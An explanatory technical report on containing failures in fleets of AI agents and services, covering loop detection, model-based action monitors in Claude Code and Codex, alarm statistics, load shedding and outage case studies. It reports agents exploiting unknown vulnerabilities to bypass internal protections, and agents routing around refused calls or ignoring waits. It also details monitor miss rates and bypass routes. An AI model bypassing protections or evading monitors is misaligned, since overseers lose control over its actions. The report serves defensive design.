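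The drawback of this protection was that the budget admitted only 14 per cent of the purchases in the rush and then blocked ordinary ones until the next period. The protection also depended on good estimates. When the program's estimates were half the true loss, the fleet exceeded the limit in 32 per cent of runs. The figure was 59 per cent when the event that set off the rush also made losses harder to recover, because the program had estimated the loss from each purchase without accounting for the others. These numbers come from a simulation with invented purchases, but any breaker that counts losses, simulated or real, can open only after somebody has lost something.

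#### Loops

Repetition is easier to detect than bad judgement. Most agent frameworks let a programmer cap the number of turns or iterations, according to *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026). The documentation for the LangChain framework warns that removing the cap may cause infinite loops. With only a cap, a looping agent wastes steps until it reaches the limit, so some systems look for the repetition itself.

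*RADAgent* (2026), which runs genetics software through an open model, reminds the model to finish when it keeps repeating a tool call. The reminder fired 14 times and ended the loop in 12 cases, while the other two loops continued until they reached the cap on calls. The sample is small, but it suggests that a mild intervention can often replace a hard stop.

Predicting from repetitive behaviour that an agent will fail is harder. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) replayed recorded runs of SWE-agent, a programming agent, through a monitor that checked for cycles and stalls. The monitor flagged 95.5 per cent of the failed runs, and 85.9 per cent of its alarms were correct. The reported improvement over chance was only a factor of 1.02, which implies that about 84 per cent of the runs failed, so an alarm on every run would have been correct almost as often. At a stricter setting, the monitor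 raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3 per cent of failures. That setting would suit a breaker that resets agents automatically. Neither setting is designed to catch an agent that completes the wrong task without looping or stalling.

### Monitors that read actions

A monitor can also read each proposed action before it runs and block any that looks harmful. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's, Codex, both use a model as the monitor and add a breaker that counts its denials.

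In Codex, the monitor reviews actions that would reach outside the sandbox, the restricted area where the agent normally works. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the breaker aborts the current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. After three consecutive denials or 20 in a session, Claude Code's breaker hands control to a person, or ends the process if nobody is there. Neither breaker has a half-open state that resumes work automatically.

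A single denial is much less disruptive. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task, and OpenAI's system explicitly tells it not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 720 needed review, and the monitor denied seven. The agent found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

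Measurements of how many harmful actions these monitors catch vary widely. Anthropic published one set of figures when it introduced its monitor and another in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, from besthub.dev, summarises an outside stress test with a much less favourable result.

| Test | Harmful actions caught | False alarms |
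|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 83% | 0.4% of 10,000 real calls |
| Anthropic, a dangerous command shown to 1,053 testers | 89% | Not given |
| Trębacz and colleagues, artificial cases of overeager agents | 90.3% | Not given |
| besthub.dev, 142 actions beyond the agent's authority | 19% | 19.8% of 111 acceptable actions |

The stress test used 128 scenarios that varied the risk and the number of objects an action could affect, so its cases were probably more ambiguous than everyday work. It also counted actions that the monitor never received. Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside a project without review, and the published rates imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions bypassed the monitor this way. The monitor approved the other 64. Similarly, in most of its own misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly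 concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

A monitor built on the same model as the agent may share the agent's blind spots, so an operator shouldn't assume that a catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes will hold for mistakes caused by a shared flaw.

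People are not clearly better. In Anthropic's study, the 1,053 paid testers caught the planted command only 13.6 per cent of the time. Their rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had little to lose in a test environment, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison. Still, we would expect this decline in people who approve nearly everything all day.

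### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose a fleet takes a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the rest:

true alarms = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The operator gets about 1,009 alarms a day, and fewer than one in a hundred is real. Spending five minutes on each would take 84 hours of work a day. If each alarm halted a cell instead, the fleet would hardly run.

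A more cautious monitor catches more harmful actions but raises more false alarms. The two stages of Anthropic's monitor illustrate this trade-off. The first stage, a quick filter, missed 6.6 per cent of the 52 overeager actions and raised false alarms on 8.5 per cent of ordinary calls. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one flags, which reduced false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised the missed share to 17 per cent. Over a million ordinary calls, the second stage would reduce false alarms from 85,000 to 4,000.

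A better approach is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. One alarm is weak evidence, so the response should be mild, such as denying a single action and letting the agent try another way. Several alarms close together justify stopping the instance. A running total needs adjusting for long sessions, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, an agent would collect 20 denials after about 5,000 harmless calls, enough to trip Claude Code's breaker. Three consecutive denials are less likely to result from false alarms, although an agent that repeats one harmless but suspicious-looking action could also produce them.

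### Counting across a cell

The breakers in Codex and Claude Code count denials within one turn or session. If a shared flaw led 1,000 instances to attempt one harmful action each, the monitors might issue 1,000 denials without tripping any breaker. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes the general problem, in which separately monitored agents each look normal but their combined behaviour reveals a fault.

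Counting across a cell makes such a flaw visible. Suppose a cell has 100 instances and normally produces an average of 2 odd events every ten minutes. An odd event might be a denied action, an unusually large deletion or a refund without an order number. If the events are independent, the probability of exactly *k* of them in ten minutes follows the Poisson distribution, where λ is the average:

P(*k*) = e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!

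The chance that the breaker opens is the sum of the probabilities at or above the threshold. The table compares normal operation with a flaw that raises the average to 10.

| Threshold in ten minutes | Opens by chance (average 2) | Opens because of the flaw (average 10) | False trips in one cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 events | 1.7% | 93% | About 2 a day |
| 8 events | 0.1% | 78% | About 1 every 6 days |
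| 10 events | 0.005% | 54% | About 1 every 5 months |

With a threshold of 8 events, the breaker would open within two ten-minute periods about 95 per cent of the time. A breaker that watched only one instance would almost never open, because the flaw raises that instance's average from one odd event in 500 minutes to only one in 100. Even with a threshold of 3 events, it would have about a 0.015 per cent chance of opening in any ten-minute period.

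Counting still works when the trigger reaches every cell, because each cell has its own breaker and event counts rise equally in all of them. Adding the counts together helps detect weaker flaws. If a flaw only doubles the average count per cell, from 2 to 4, a cell reaches 8 events about 5 per cent of the time. The average total across ten cells rises from 20 to 40. A fleet-wide alarm set at 36 events would go off less than 0.1 per cent of the time without the flaw and about 76 per cent of the time with it.

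Real events are less independent and less steady than the Poisson distribution assumes. One confused instance may produce eight denials by itself, and a sale or a holiday may make unusual requests common everywhere. Counting the instances with an odd event, instead of the events themselves, keeps one confused instance from inflating the count. Sales and holidays are harder to handle because a harmless change that reaches every customer looks much like a shared flaw. An operator can reduce the harm from a mistake by responding in steps. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes breakers that begin by slowing particular agents and go as far as pausing all non-essential activity. In a cell, the first step might halve the rate of actions, and the second might suspend deletions and payments while lookups continue.

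Counting also takes time. In the example with an average of 10, the eighth odd event arrives after about eight minutes. By then, the cell's 100 instances have taken about 1,600 actions, at two actions a minute each. If the harmful ones are reversible edits, the breaker is probably enough, but for payments and deletions the operator also needs a limit that applies before each action.

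## Load shedding, retries and outages that sustain themselves

A circuit breaker protects callers from a service that has stopped responding. The service may also need protection, because its callers can prevent it from recovering long after the original fault has gone. *Load shedding* protects the service by refusing some requests early so that it can complete the rest.

### How overload becomes collapse

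A server that receives slightly more work than it can handle may end up doing almost no useful work. Suppose a server completes 100 requests a second in the order they arrive, and each caller gives up after five seconds. If 110 requests arrive every second, the queue grows by 10 a second, so after 50 seconds it holds 500 requests and a new one waits five seconds. From then on, callers have given up by the time the server reaches their requests. The server usually has no way to detect this, so it processes the requests anyway. It could have answered 91 per cent of callers in time, but it now answers almost none.

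The damage also outlasts the surge. If the extra traffic continues for two minutes, the queue reaches 1,200 requests. When demand drops to 90 requests a second, the queue shrinks by 10 a second, and the server spends another 70 seconds working for callers who have given up. A chart of completed requests would look healthy throughout, so engineers also measure *goodput*, the number of requests completed while the caller is still waiting.

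The callers described so far don't retry failed calls, but most programs do. If each attempt fails with probability *p* and a program makes up to three attempts, the average number of attempts is 1 + *p* + *p*². When 1 per cent of calls fail by chance, retries add about 1 per cent to the load and reduce the failure rate to one in a million. But when every call fails because the service is overloaded, retries triple the load.

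Retries in several layers multiply. For example, a shop's app calls an ordering service, which calls a payment service, which calls a database. If the database fails and all three programs make up to three attempts, one customer's order can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 database calls. Five such layers could produce 243. Three attempts may seem reasonable to each layer's engineers, who may not know what the other layers do. If only one layer retries, the database gets at most three calls.

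### Outages that outlive their trigger

The outages that can result are called *metastable failures*, a term from *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021). A trigger pushes a system into a bad state, and the system's own behaviour keeps it there after the trigger has gone. Bronson and colleagues treat this feedback loop as the real cause, since many different triggers can start the same loop.

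Suppose a service can answer 1,000 calls a second and 900 new callers arrive each second. Each caller waits two seconds for an answer before trying again, and tries at most three times. The service's queue holds up to 10,000 calls. A network fault then cuts the service to 500 calls a second for 20 seconds.

| Stage | Capacity per second | Calls arriving per second | Calls answered in time per second |
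|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| During the fault | 500 | Rises from 900 to 2,700 | Falls to almost none |
| After the fault | 1,000 | 2,700 | Almost none |

The queue fills within ten seconds. When full capacity returns, the service needs ten seconds to work through the queue, but callers wait only two seconds. Every attempt therefore fails, and because each caller makes three attempts, 2,700 calls a second keep the queue full. The service could stay down all day even though its full capacity has returned.

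The outage continues because the service spends its capacity on calls that have already timed out. If it served only callers who were still waiting, it would handle 1,000 a second, more than the 900 who arrive, and the backlog would clear.

The queue will drain only if the operator cuts new callers to fewer than 333 a second, because 333 callers making three attempts each send about 1,000 calls, which is all the service can handle. Before the fault it handled 900 callers a second, so demand must fall by 63 per cent before it can recover. Bronson and colleagues call such a system "vulnerable", meaning that it works normally but a brief disturbance can cause an outage that continues after the disturbance ends. Operators often accept this risk because staying below 333 callers a second would leave two-thirds of the capacity idle.

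Metastable failures aren't rare. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang et al., 2022) examined 22 of them at 11 organisations and found that retries helped sustain about half. It also concluded that at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade were metastable. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs et al., 2025) uses mathematical models and simulations to find metastable states before a system goes into service. Ordinary load tests can easily miss these states because a vulnerable system passes any test that doesn't also disturb it.

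### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to refuse calls early. If the service in the example lets only 1,000 calls wait, each one waits at most a second and gets its answer in time. The service then satisfies callers faster than new ones arrive, so the outage ends soon after capacity returns. Callers can also send a deadline with each call so the service can discard calls that nobody is waiting for.

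Refusing a call must take little work. In a simple model of the example where refused callers retry immediately, the service recovers if a refusal takes a tenth as much work as an answer. If a refusal takes three-tenths as much, the service gets stuck at about 570 answers a second and uses over 40 per cent of its capacity on refusals. A service that checks a caller's identity and loads the account before refusing could easily do that much work per refusal.

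*Priorities* determine which calls to refuse. Suppose a service's capacity falls to 500 calls a second while 300 payments and 600 product previews arrive each second. Picking calls at random would complete about 167 payments a second, while putting payments first would complete all 300 and leave room for 200 previews. When agents make the calls, ordinary code should set the priority by the kind of task, because an agent trying to finish its work may mark everything urgent.

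A *retry budget* limits retries to a fraction of successful calls. In a common design, a client program gains a tenth of a token for each success and uses a whole token for each retry. It can retry after occasional random failures, but in a serious outage it runs out of tokens and stops retrying. In the example, arrivals fall from 2,700 to 900 a second, the queue shrinks by 100 a second, and after 80 seconds it is short enough for callers to get answers in time again.

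Clients can also wait longer after each failure, perhaps one second, then two, then four, and add a random amount to each delay to spread out their retries. Without the random amount, a thousand clients that fail at the same moment would all retry one second later and overload the service again.

The delays help more when calls come from a fixed group of clients than when new callers keep arriving. On a public website, 900 new callers arrive each second however long the earlier ones wait, so if each still makes three attempts, the delays only postpone the 2,700 calls. Clients in a fixed group send nothing while they wait, so a thousand agent instances that each retry once a minute on average send only about 17 calls a second. Growing delays suit a fleet of agents unusually well, provided that new tasks don't keep starting new instances.

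An *admission limit* caps the amount of work in progress. If a call normally takes 0.1 seconds, a service that handles 1,000 calls a second has 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 in progress. If calls slow to 0.2 seconds, a limit of 100 automatically reduces admissions to 500 a second. Separate limits for each caller or cell stop any one of them from taking all 100 places.

After a collapse, operators need a *slow restart*, in which they empty the queue, let in a small share of callers and add more as the service proves stable. In the example, starting with 300 callers a second would be safe even if all their first attempts failed. Microsoft did something similar after a failure in Azure, its cloud platform, in October 2025. Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025) describes the recovery as deliberately gradual, to avoid overloading services as they came back. Google had such an overload in June of that year,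 when restarting servers overwhelmed a database they all needed.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes. The official period of impact ran from 16:20 UTC that day to 16:10 the next, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), though not everyone was without email for all of it. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, reported losing service for nearly 18 hours. Okunytė (2026), in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital*, reported that the outage blocked chlorine alerts at a German theme-park hotel, where 15 guests were injured.

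#### The flaw and its trigger

The failure began in a network gateway, a large group of servers that carry connections to Exchange and other services. In July, Microsoft had installed a defective Windows fix made for these servers. Under heavy load, parts of one process competed for the same lock, which only one of them could hold at a time, until the server ran out of processor time and memory.

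The competition was worse on servers with more processor cores. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's load tests missed the defect because they concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores. The fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

According to Microsoft's final incident report (2026), three conditions together set off the defect. First, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved onto the gateway that Exchange used. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Says More Than 80% of Gateway Servers Went Unresponsive* (2026) puts the move at 01:07 UTC on 12 November, about 15 hours before the recorded start of the outage. Second, nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was out of service, so each remaining server had to carry about 16 per cent more traffic, even without Teams. Third,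 North American traffic reached its daily peak.

Microsoft attributed the missing capacity to a separate issue from the previous day in its preliminary report, but to planned maintenance in its final report. It considers the combination of the three conditions normal and says they would have caused no disruption without the defect.

#### How it spread

When servers stopped responding, automatic failover sent their traffic to healthy servers around the world. Those servers had the same defect, and the extra load triggered it there too. Over 80 per cent of the gateway servers eventually became unresponsive. Splitting the normal traffic equally among the rest would have given each one five times its usual load.

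Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) reconstructs how the failure spread, using traffic data that its network-monitoring company, Kentik, collected from many broadband providers. Traffic collapsed first in Santiago and Chicago, at about 17:33 UTC. Eight minutes later it had also collapsed across most of the United States and Canada, and by 17:52 the failure had reached India, Brazil and London. An hour after the collapse began, total Exchange traffic was down 84 per cent.

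The order of these failures is good evidence that failover spread the outage. Traffic in India collapsed just before 11:30 p.m. local time, so local demand is an unlikely explanation. The servers shared a flaw, but they failed in a cascade because each failure sent more of the triggering load to the remaining servers.

Microsoft had divided the gateway into partitions to keep regional failures separate. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, acknowledged that the usual bulkheads between them "did not stop the cascading failure." The partitions were unlikely to contain an overload while failover could move traffic between them.

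Isolation between separate gateway systems worked better. Microsoft runs two, and Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive moved their traffic away from the failing one. Infoblox found that traffic to these services kept to its normal daily patterns, although some features that needed Exchange data still failed. Exchange itself had too much traffic to move.

#### Why recovery took so long

Email programs and phones kept trying to connect. Connection attempts rose as much as 68 per cent above the expected level, while responses fell about 73 per cent below it. When servers came back, the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again. Infoblox classifies this as a metastable failure.

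The evidence mostly supports that description. By the early hours of 13 November, the American peak had passed and Teams was no longer using the gateway, but Exchange was still down. But connection attempts also eased overnight without a general recovery, so retries probably don't fully explain the outage. The defect was still in place, and Microsoft's automated recovery was not designed to revive so many unresponsive servers.

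Microsoft says the delay occurred because engineers had to find a months-old defect, restart each server once before installing the fix and again to activate it, and repeat this across a very large number of servers. The usual tools for undoing recent changes could not quickly remove such an old one. While looking for a remedy, engineers isolated some servers, restarted them and returned traffic to check that they stayed up, according to a Microsoft statement collected in *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026).

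Engineers began rolling out the fix at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, nearly 14 hours after the collapse. They brought servers back in batches, starting with Asia Pacific and then Europe, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Some batches covered more than half of a region. In Kentik's data, traffic started to recover at about 11:20, when connection attempts jumped again as waiting clients returned. By 18:10, traffic was about 6 per cent above the expected level, according to CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe*.

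Slower retries helped save the mail. Exchange normally holds a message it can't deliver and tries again later. During the outage, Microsoft extended the retry period to 48 hours so that fewer messages would bounce. It found that no business messages were permanently lost, although some sent to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days expired.

Microsoft says AI tooling did not cause the change. Its repairs run into 2027, and some have no date, according to 365Fanatic. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) reports that Microsoft's commitments include improving automated outage notices by the end of 2026. Better notices would help customers respond sooner but wouldn't contain a similar failure.

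To do that, Microsoft would need to limit how much traffic failover can move between regions. For example, each region could accept outside traffic up to 10 per cent of its own capacity and refuse the rest. North America would probably still have gone down on 12 November, but Europe and Asia might well have kept working. The drawback is that a region with an ordinary local fault could shift less traffic to the others, even when they had plenty of spare capacity.

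### Agents as callers

The email programs in Microsoft's outage followed fixed retry rules. An agent can decide for itself to try again, and its framework and client library may each add another layer of retries. If all three layers try three times, one decision to look up an order can again become 27 calls.

An agent can also replan. Suppose the order-lookup tool rejects a call because its database is overloaded. The agent tries the search tool, then opens the shop's internal website in a browser, then asks another agent to look up the order. All four routes lead to the same database. If the agent makes three attempts on each route, the database receives 12 calls, but a counter on any one route records only three. A thousand instances doing this would send 12,000 calls instead of 1,000.

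A retry budget for agents should therefore cover the whole task and count calls by the service they eventually reach. A gateway between the agents and their tools could keep that count, if somebody has recorded which tools depend on which services. The gateway could also tell the agent that the database is overloaded and that other routes to it are closed for the next minute. It should enforce the wait itself, since an agent may ignore the message.

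Replanning also puts load on the model provider. After each refusal, the agent usually calls the model again to decide what to do, so an overloaded database can cause a surge of model calls. If the fleet then reaches its quota with the provider, instances that never needed the database may stop as well.

An outage at the model provider affects the whole fleet at once, and every instance may start retrying in the same few seconds. This is easier to manage in one respect, because an agent can't replan without its model, so ordinary code controls the retries. Random delays that grow after each failed attempt should work well. The surge of requests when the provider returns needs the same care as restarting a fleet after a deliberate halt.

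#### Refusals in the middle of a task

Load shedding can be wasteful when a task needs many calls. Refusing one page view costs a website visitor one page. An agent refused on the 41st of 50 calls may lose all the work it has done so far. If each call succeeds with probability *q* and any refusal forces the agent to start again, the average number of calls needed to complete a task of *n* calls is:

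calls per completed task = (1 − *q*^*n*) / ((1 − *q*) × *q*^*n*)

The table applies this to tasks of 50 calls.

| Calls refused | Tasks completed without a restart | Average calls per completed task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50 |
| 1% | 61% | 65 |
| 2% | 36% | 87 |
| 5% | 8% | 240 |

A service that sheds load by refusing 5 per cent of calls could therefore receive almost five times as many calls. The extra calls lead to more refusals, which cause more restarts. This is the kind of feedback loop that sustains a metastable failure, even though the service receives each call as a first attempt.

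The table shows an extreme case, because many agents can resume from saved progress after a refusal and repeat only the refused call, which avoids most of the waste. Operators can also limit admissions by whole task, refusing new tasks while the system is busy and keeping enough capacity for those under way. An operator who counts only successful calls would miss the problem, because most calls succeed even in the table's bottom row.

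An agent may also keep running without the data it needs. During Microsoft's outage, the company's AI assistant Copilot Cowork could still respond to some prompts but could not reach mail, files or calendars in Exchange. An operator has to decide in advance which tasks should wait when data is unavailable, because an agent that carries on may act as if the data did not exist.

### Agents as repairers

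Failover is an automatic repair, and it made Microsoft's outage much worse. Hochstein expects a similar problem with agents that repair systems. Hochstein was responding to a proposal by Boris Tane, who has started a company based on it. Tane wants agents to respond first when something breaks, fix what they can, and page a person only when they meet something new.

Hochstein agrees that this will often work, because an automatic controller must be complex to handle many kinds of faults, and agents are extremely complex. But this complexity also makes agents harder for people to understand when they fail. Hochstein compares them to the automated controls involved in the crash of Air France Flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

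The argument also draws on a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that incident, agents exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities to bypass internal protections while pursuing their goals. A human colleague who did that to finish a task would seem unreasonable, and Hochstein expects stronger models to be no easier to predict. To respond first, repair agents also need permission to act without human approval.

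Tane's plan depends on agents recognising when a problem is beyond them, whereas Hochstein worries that they will keep trying.

Microsoft's outage makes this worry more plausible, although it involved ordinary automation. Moving traffic away from a failed server is normally the right response. Here it caused harm because every other server had the same defect and the failover system kept moving the traffic. An agent might notice that each server receiving the traffic soon failed too, and stop. But if hundreds of repair agents ran on one model and made the same wrong diagnosis, they could all move traffic or restart servers at once.

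Leaving repairs to people isn't a good alternative, because they may be too slow. Half of the 32 locations that went offline in Microsoft's outage had lost more than half their traffic within 14 minutes. Microsoft first notified customers after about 20 minutes, though its engineers may have known sooner.

Limits on repair agents therefore seem more useful than a ban. An operator could let them change one cell at a time, moving to the next only after the last has stayed healthy for several minutes. A separate program could cap the traffic they move between cells and suspend their permissions after two failed repairs. People would then take over a system that had stopped changing, with most of its cells unaltered by the agents.

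## Outages in which one fault reached every cell

Microsoft's gateway went down region by region because failover moved the load from one set of defective servers to the next. In other large outages, separate regions, clusters or computers failed together because they had the same code, read the same data or depended on the same control plane, so the fault could reach them all without any traffic moving.

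Once a service has good isolation, almost all the remaining risk of a complete outage comes from whatever its parts still share. Suppose a company runs its service in three regions, each of which is down 0.1 per cent of the time. If the regions fail independently, all three will be down together for about a third of a second per decade. If they also share a fault that stops all of them for 40 minutes once a decade, they will be down together for about 7,600 times as long.

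### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Before Google Cloud answers a request, a program called Service Control checks that the caller has permission and is within its quota. Each region has its own copy of the program and its own policy database. But quotas apply worldwide, so Google copies policy data between the regional databases almost instantly.

Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the outage to a new quota check that engineers added to Service Control on 29 May. They released the code one region at a time and saw no problems, because it ran only when it met a certain kind of policy and nobody had created one yet. The flaw therefore reached every region untested.

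Two weeks later, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy with blank fields entered the database and reached every region within seconds. The new code could not handle a missing value, so Service Control crashed. It then restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

Engineers began investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. They had included a "red button" to turn off the new check, but they didn't have it ready until about 25 minutes into the outage and didn't finish applying it everywhere until 40 minutes in. According to Google's first analysis, quoted in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, most regions recovered within two hours.

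One of the largest regions, us-central1, took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Its Service Control tasks all restarted at about the same time and overloaded the database they read from, because the program didn't add random delays to its retries. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some traffic to other databases. The outage also disabled Google's status page, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

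Google promised to spread global data gradually, even where the business wants it everywhere at once. It also promised to put new code behind flags, which let engineers turn a feature on for a few projects or regions at a time. According to Google, a flag would have exposed the flaw in staging. That may be right, but only if somebody tested the feature with an incomplete policy. Otherwise, the flag would eventually be on everywhere, and a blank field could still crash every region. Spreading the data gradually would help even then, because the first region to crash would be a warning.

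### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors through data centres in hundreds of cities. Its core proxy, the program that handles this traffic, includes a module that scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The module's machine-learning model needs a file that lists the traits, or features, it should consider. To keep up with new bots, Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network.

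At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produced the file. The query that generated the file looked up a table's columns without specifying the database, so it returned duplicates once the new permissions made a second set of tables visible (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally had about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past 200, the most the proxy had reserved memory for.

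Cloudflare was making the database change gradually, which made the fault harder to recognise. Every five minutes, the network could get a good file or a bad one, depending on whether the query had run on a part of the database with the new permissions. The whole network would therefore recover and then fail again. Engineers suspected an attack, which seemed more likely when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure, coincidentally went down at the same time.

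The first errors reached customers at 11:28, and an automated test detected them three minutes later. Engineers became confident at 13:37 that the file was responsible. At 14:24 they stopped the system from producing new files, and by 14:30 they had installed an old one everywhere, which largely restored core traffic. A backlog of login attempts then overloaded the customer dashboard, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

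#### Two proxies and one bad file

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an older proxy, FL, to a new one, FL2, and both received the oversized file. FL2 treated the problem as a fatal error, and visitors saw an error page. FL returned no errors but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, as if every visitor were a bot.

On FL, a site that used the scores to block likely bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors, while a site that ignored the scores would have noticed nothing. On FL2, visitors got errors even if the site had no rules about bots.

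Having two different programs therefore helped somewhat. Even a flawed backup can be useful if it fails less badly. At 13:05, during the outage, engineers switched two internal services to the older proxy because the problem had smaller effects there, although they knew that proxy was affected too.

It was only a partial remedy, since neither proxy could produce a correct score from the bad file. FL's failure was also harder to detect. A circuit breaker that counted errors would not have tripped while FL caused shops to reject their customers. An alarm on the average bot score would have worked better, because a large website's visitors are never all bots.

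Something similar could happen to an operator who runs half a fleet of agents on one model and half on another. If a tool starts returning a blank price, one model might stop and report the problem while the other treats the blank as zero and places the order. The operator would have some working agents left only if at least one of the models stopped or requested help.

#### The "Fail Small" plan

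Cloudflare already released software to employees first, then to free customers, and then to a growing share of everyone else. Configuration changes, however, reached 90 per cent of servers within seconds, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). Cloudflare released the feature file this way, as well as the change that caused another outage on 5 December. Its subsequent plan, "Code Orange: Fail Small", was to release configuration as carefully as software.

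It also dealt with slow repairs. During both outages, Cloudflare's security systems kept some engineers from the tools they needed. In November, many customers couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, and Turnstile was down.

In spring 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had finished the work. A new system called Snapstone releases most configuration changes in steps and reverses them automatically if the network's health declines. A server that cannot read a new file now keeps using the old one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If there is no old file, the server either lets traffic through or blocks it, depending on what engineers decided in advance for each product. Cloudflare also created backup ways into 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using them on 7 April.

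Cloudflare has also begun running separate copies of its services for different groups of customers. One copy of Workers, its system for running customers' programs, serves only free customers and gets each change first. Even with this gradual process, Cloudflare released more than 50 changes to Workers in one week.

Cloudflare expects that a repeat of November's fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system reversed it. This is only a prediction, but the mechanism is convincing. According to Cloudflare, a different failure on 20 February 2026, while the work was still under way, withdrew the internet routes of some customers who bring their own network addresses. It was much smaller than November's outage, but this kind of failure might have stayed small anyway.

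### AWS, October 2025

The AWS failure began in one region, Northern Virginia, and mostly stayed there. It affected DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. In each region, one component plans which addresses to publish and another, the Enactor, publishes them. AWS ran three independent Enactors, each in a different data-centre zone, so that losing a zone would not stop the updates.

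AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a race condition between two Enactors. One checked that its plan was newer than the published one, but was then unusually delayed. Meanwhile, the other published a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The delayed Enactor, relying on its outdated check, overwrote the new plan with its old one. The clean-up then deleted that old plan, and with it every address for DynamoDB in the region.

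The Enactors ran on separate machines in separate zones, but they all wrote to the same record. Running several Enactors protected DynamoDB against the loss of a zone, but it also introduced this fault, which could not have happened with only one.

The addresses vanished at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes and restored the records by hand at 2:25 a.m. Other systems took much longer to recover. The system that manages the servers for EC2, AWS's service for renting computers, had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that its attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. Engineers eventually restricted new work and restarted parts of the system. The whole disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours.

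#### How far the regional boundary held

Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia arrived late. EC2 instances already running in Virginia also stayed up. The failures outside the region came from features that depended on Virginia, a dependency most customers had no reason to know about.

Some customers could not sign in to AWS's management website in other regions. For about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, could not run queries anywhere in the world if they used AWS's standard user credentials. A defect made Redshift look up users' groups in Virginia. Customers with separate Redshift logins were unaffected.

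AWS's support website failed similarly to Cloudflare's older proxy. It switched to another region as planned, but a system that supplied account information began returning invalid data, and the website locked out legitimate customers. AWS had designed the site to keep working if this system didn't respond, but not to handle an invalid response.

AWS turned off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the flaw. The other regions had presumably been running the same defective program, but they stayed up because the unlucky timing that triggered the flaw was confined to the Virginia region. AWS also decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when its health checks fail, because false alarms had taken working servers out of service that morning.

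### OpenAI, 11 December 2024

OpenAI runs its models on hundreds of clusters, which are groups of servers managed by a program called Kubernetes. Each cluster has its own control plane. On 11 December 2024, engineers added a service to every cluster to monitor its control plane, and the service overloaded the control planes. Every server in a cluster began making resource-intensive requests, and each request used more resources in larger clusters. Testing didn't reveal the problem because the test cluster was too small.

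The clusters could in principle serve users without their control planes, but they needed the control planes to look up one another's addresses. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, each server kept copies of recent addresses, which hid the damage for about 20 minutes. A gradual release helps only if each step lasts long enough for a fault to appear. This change went out to all the clusters between 2:51 and 3:20 p.m. Pacific time, and the first alerts came at 3:13. If the rollout went at an even pace, about three-quarters of the clusters already had the faulty service by then.

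OpenAI's engineers knew the cause by 3:16, as customers began to notice problems, but most of the outage came after that. They needed the control planes to remove the monitoring service, and the control planes were too overloaded to respond. They tried shrinking the clusters, blocking requests and adding capacity at the same time. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38.

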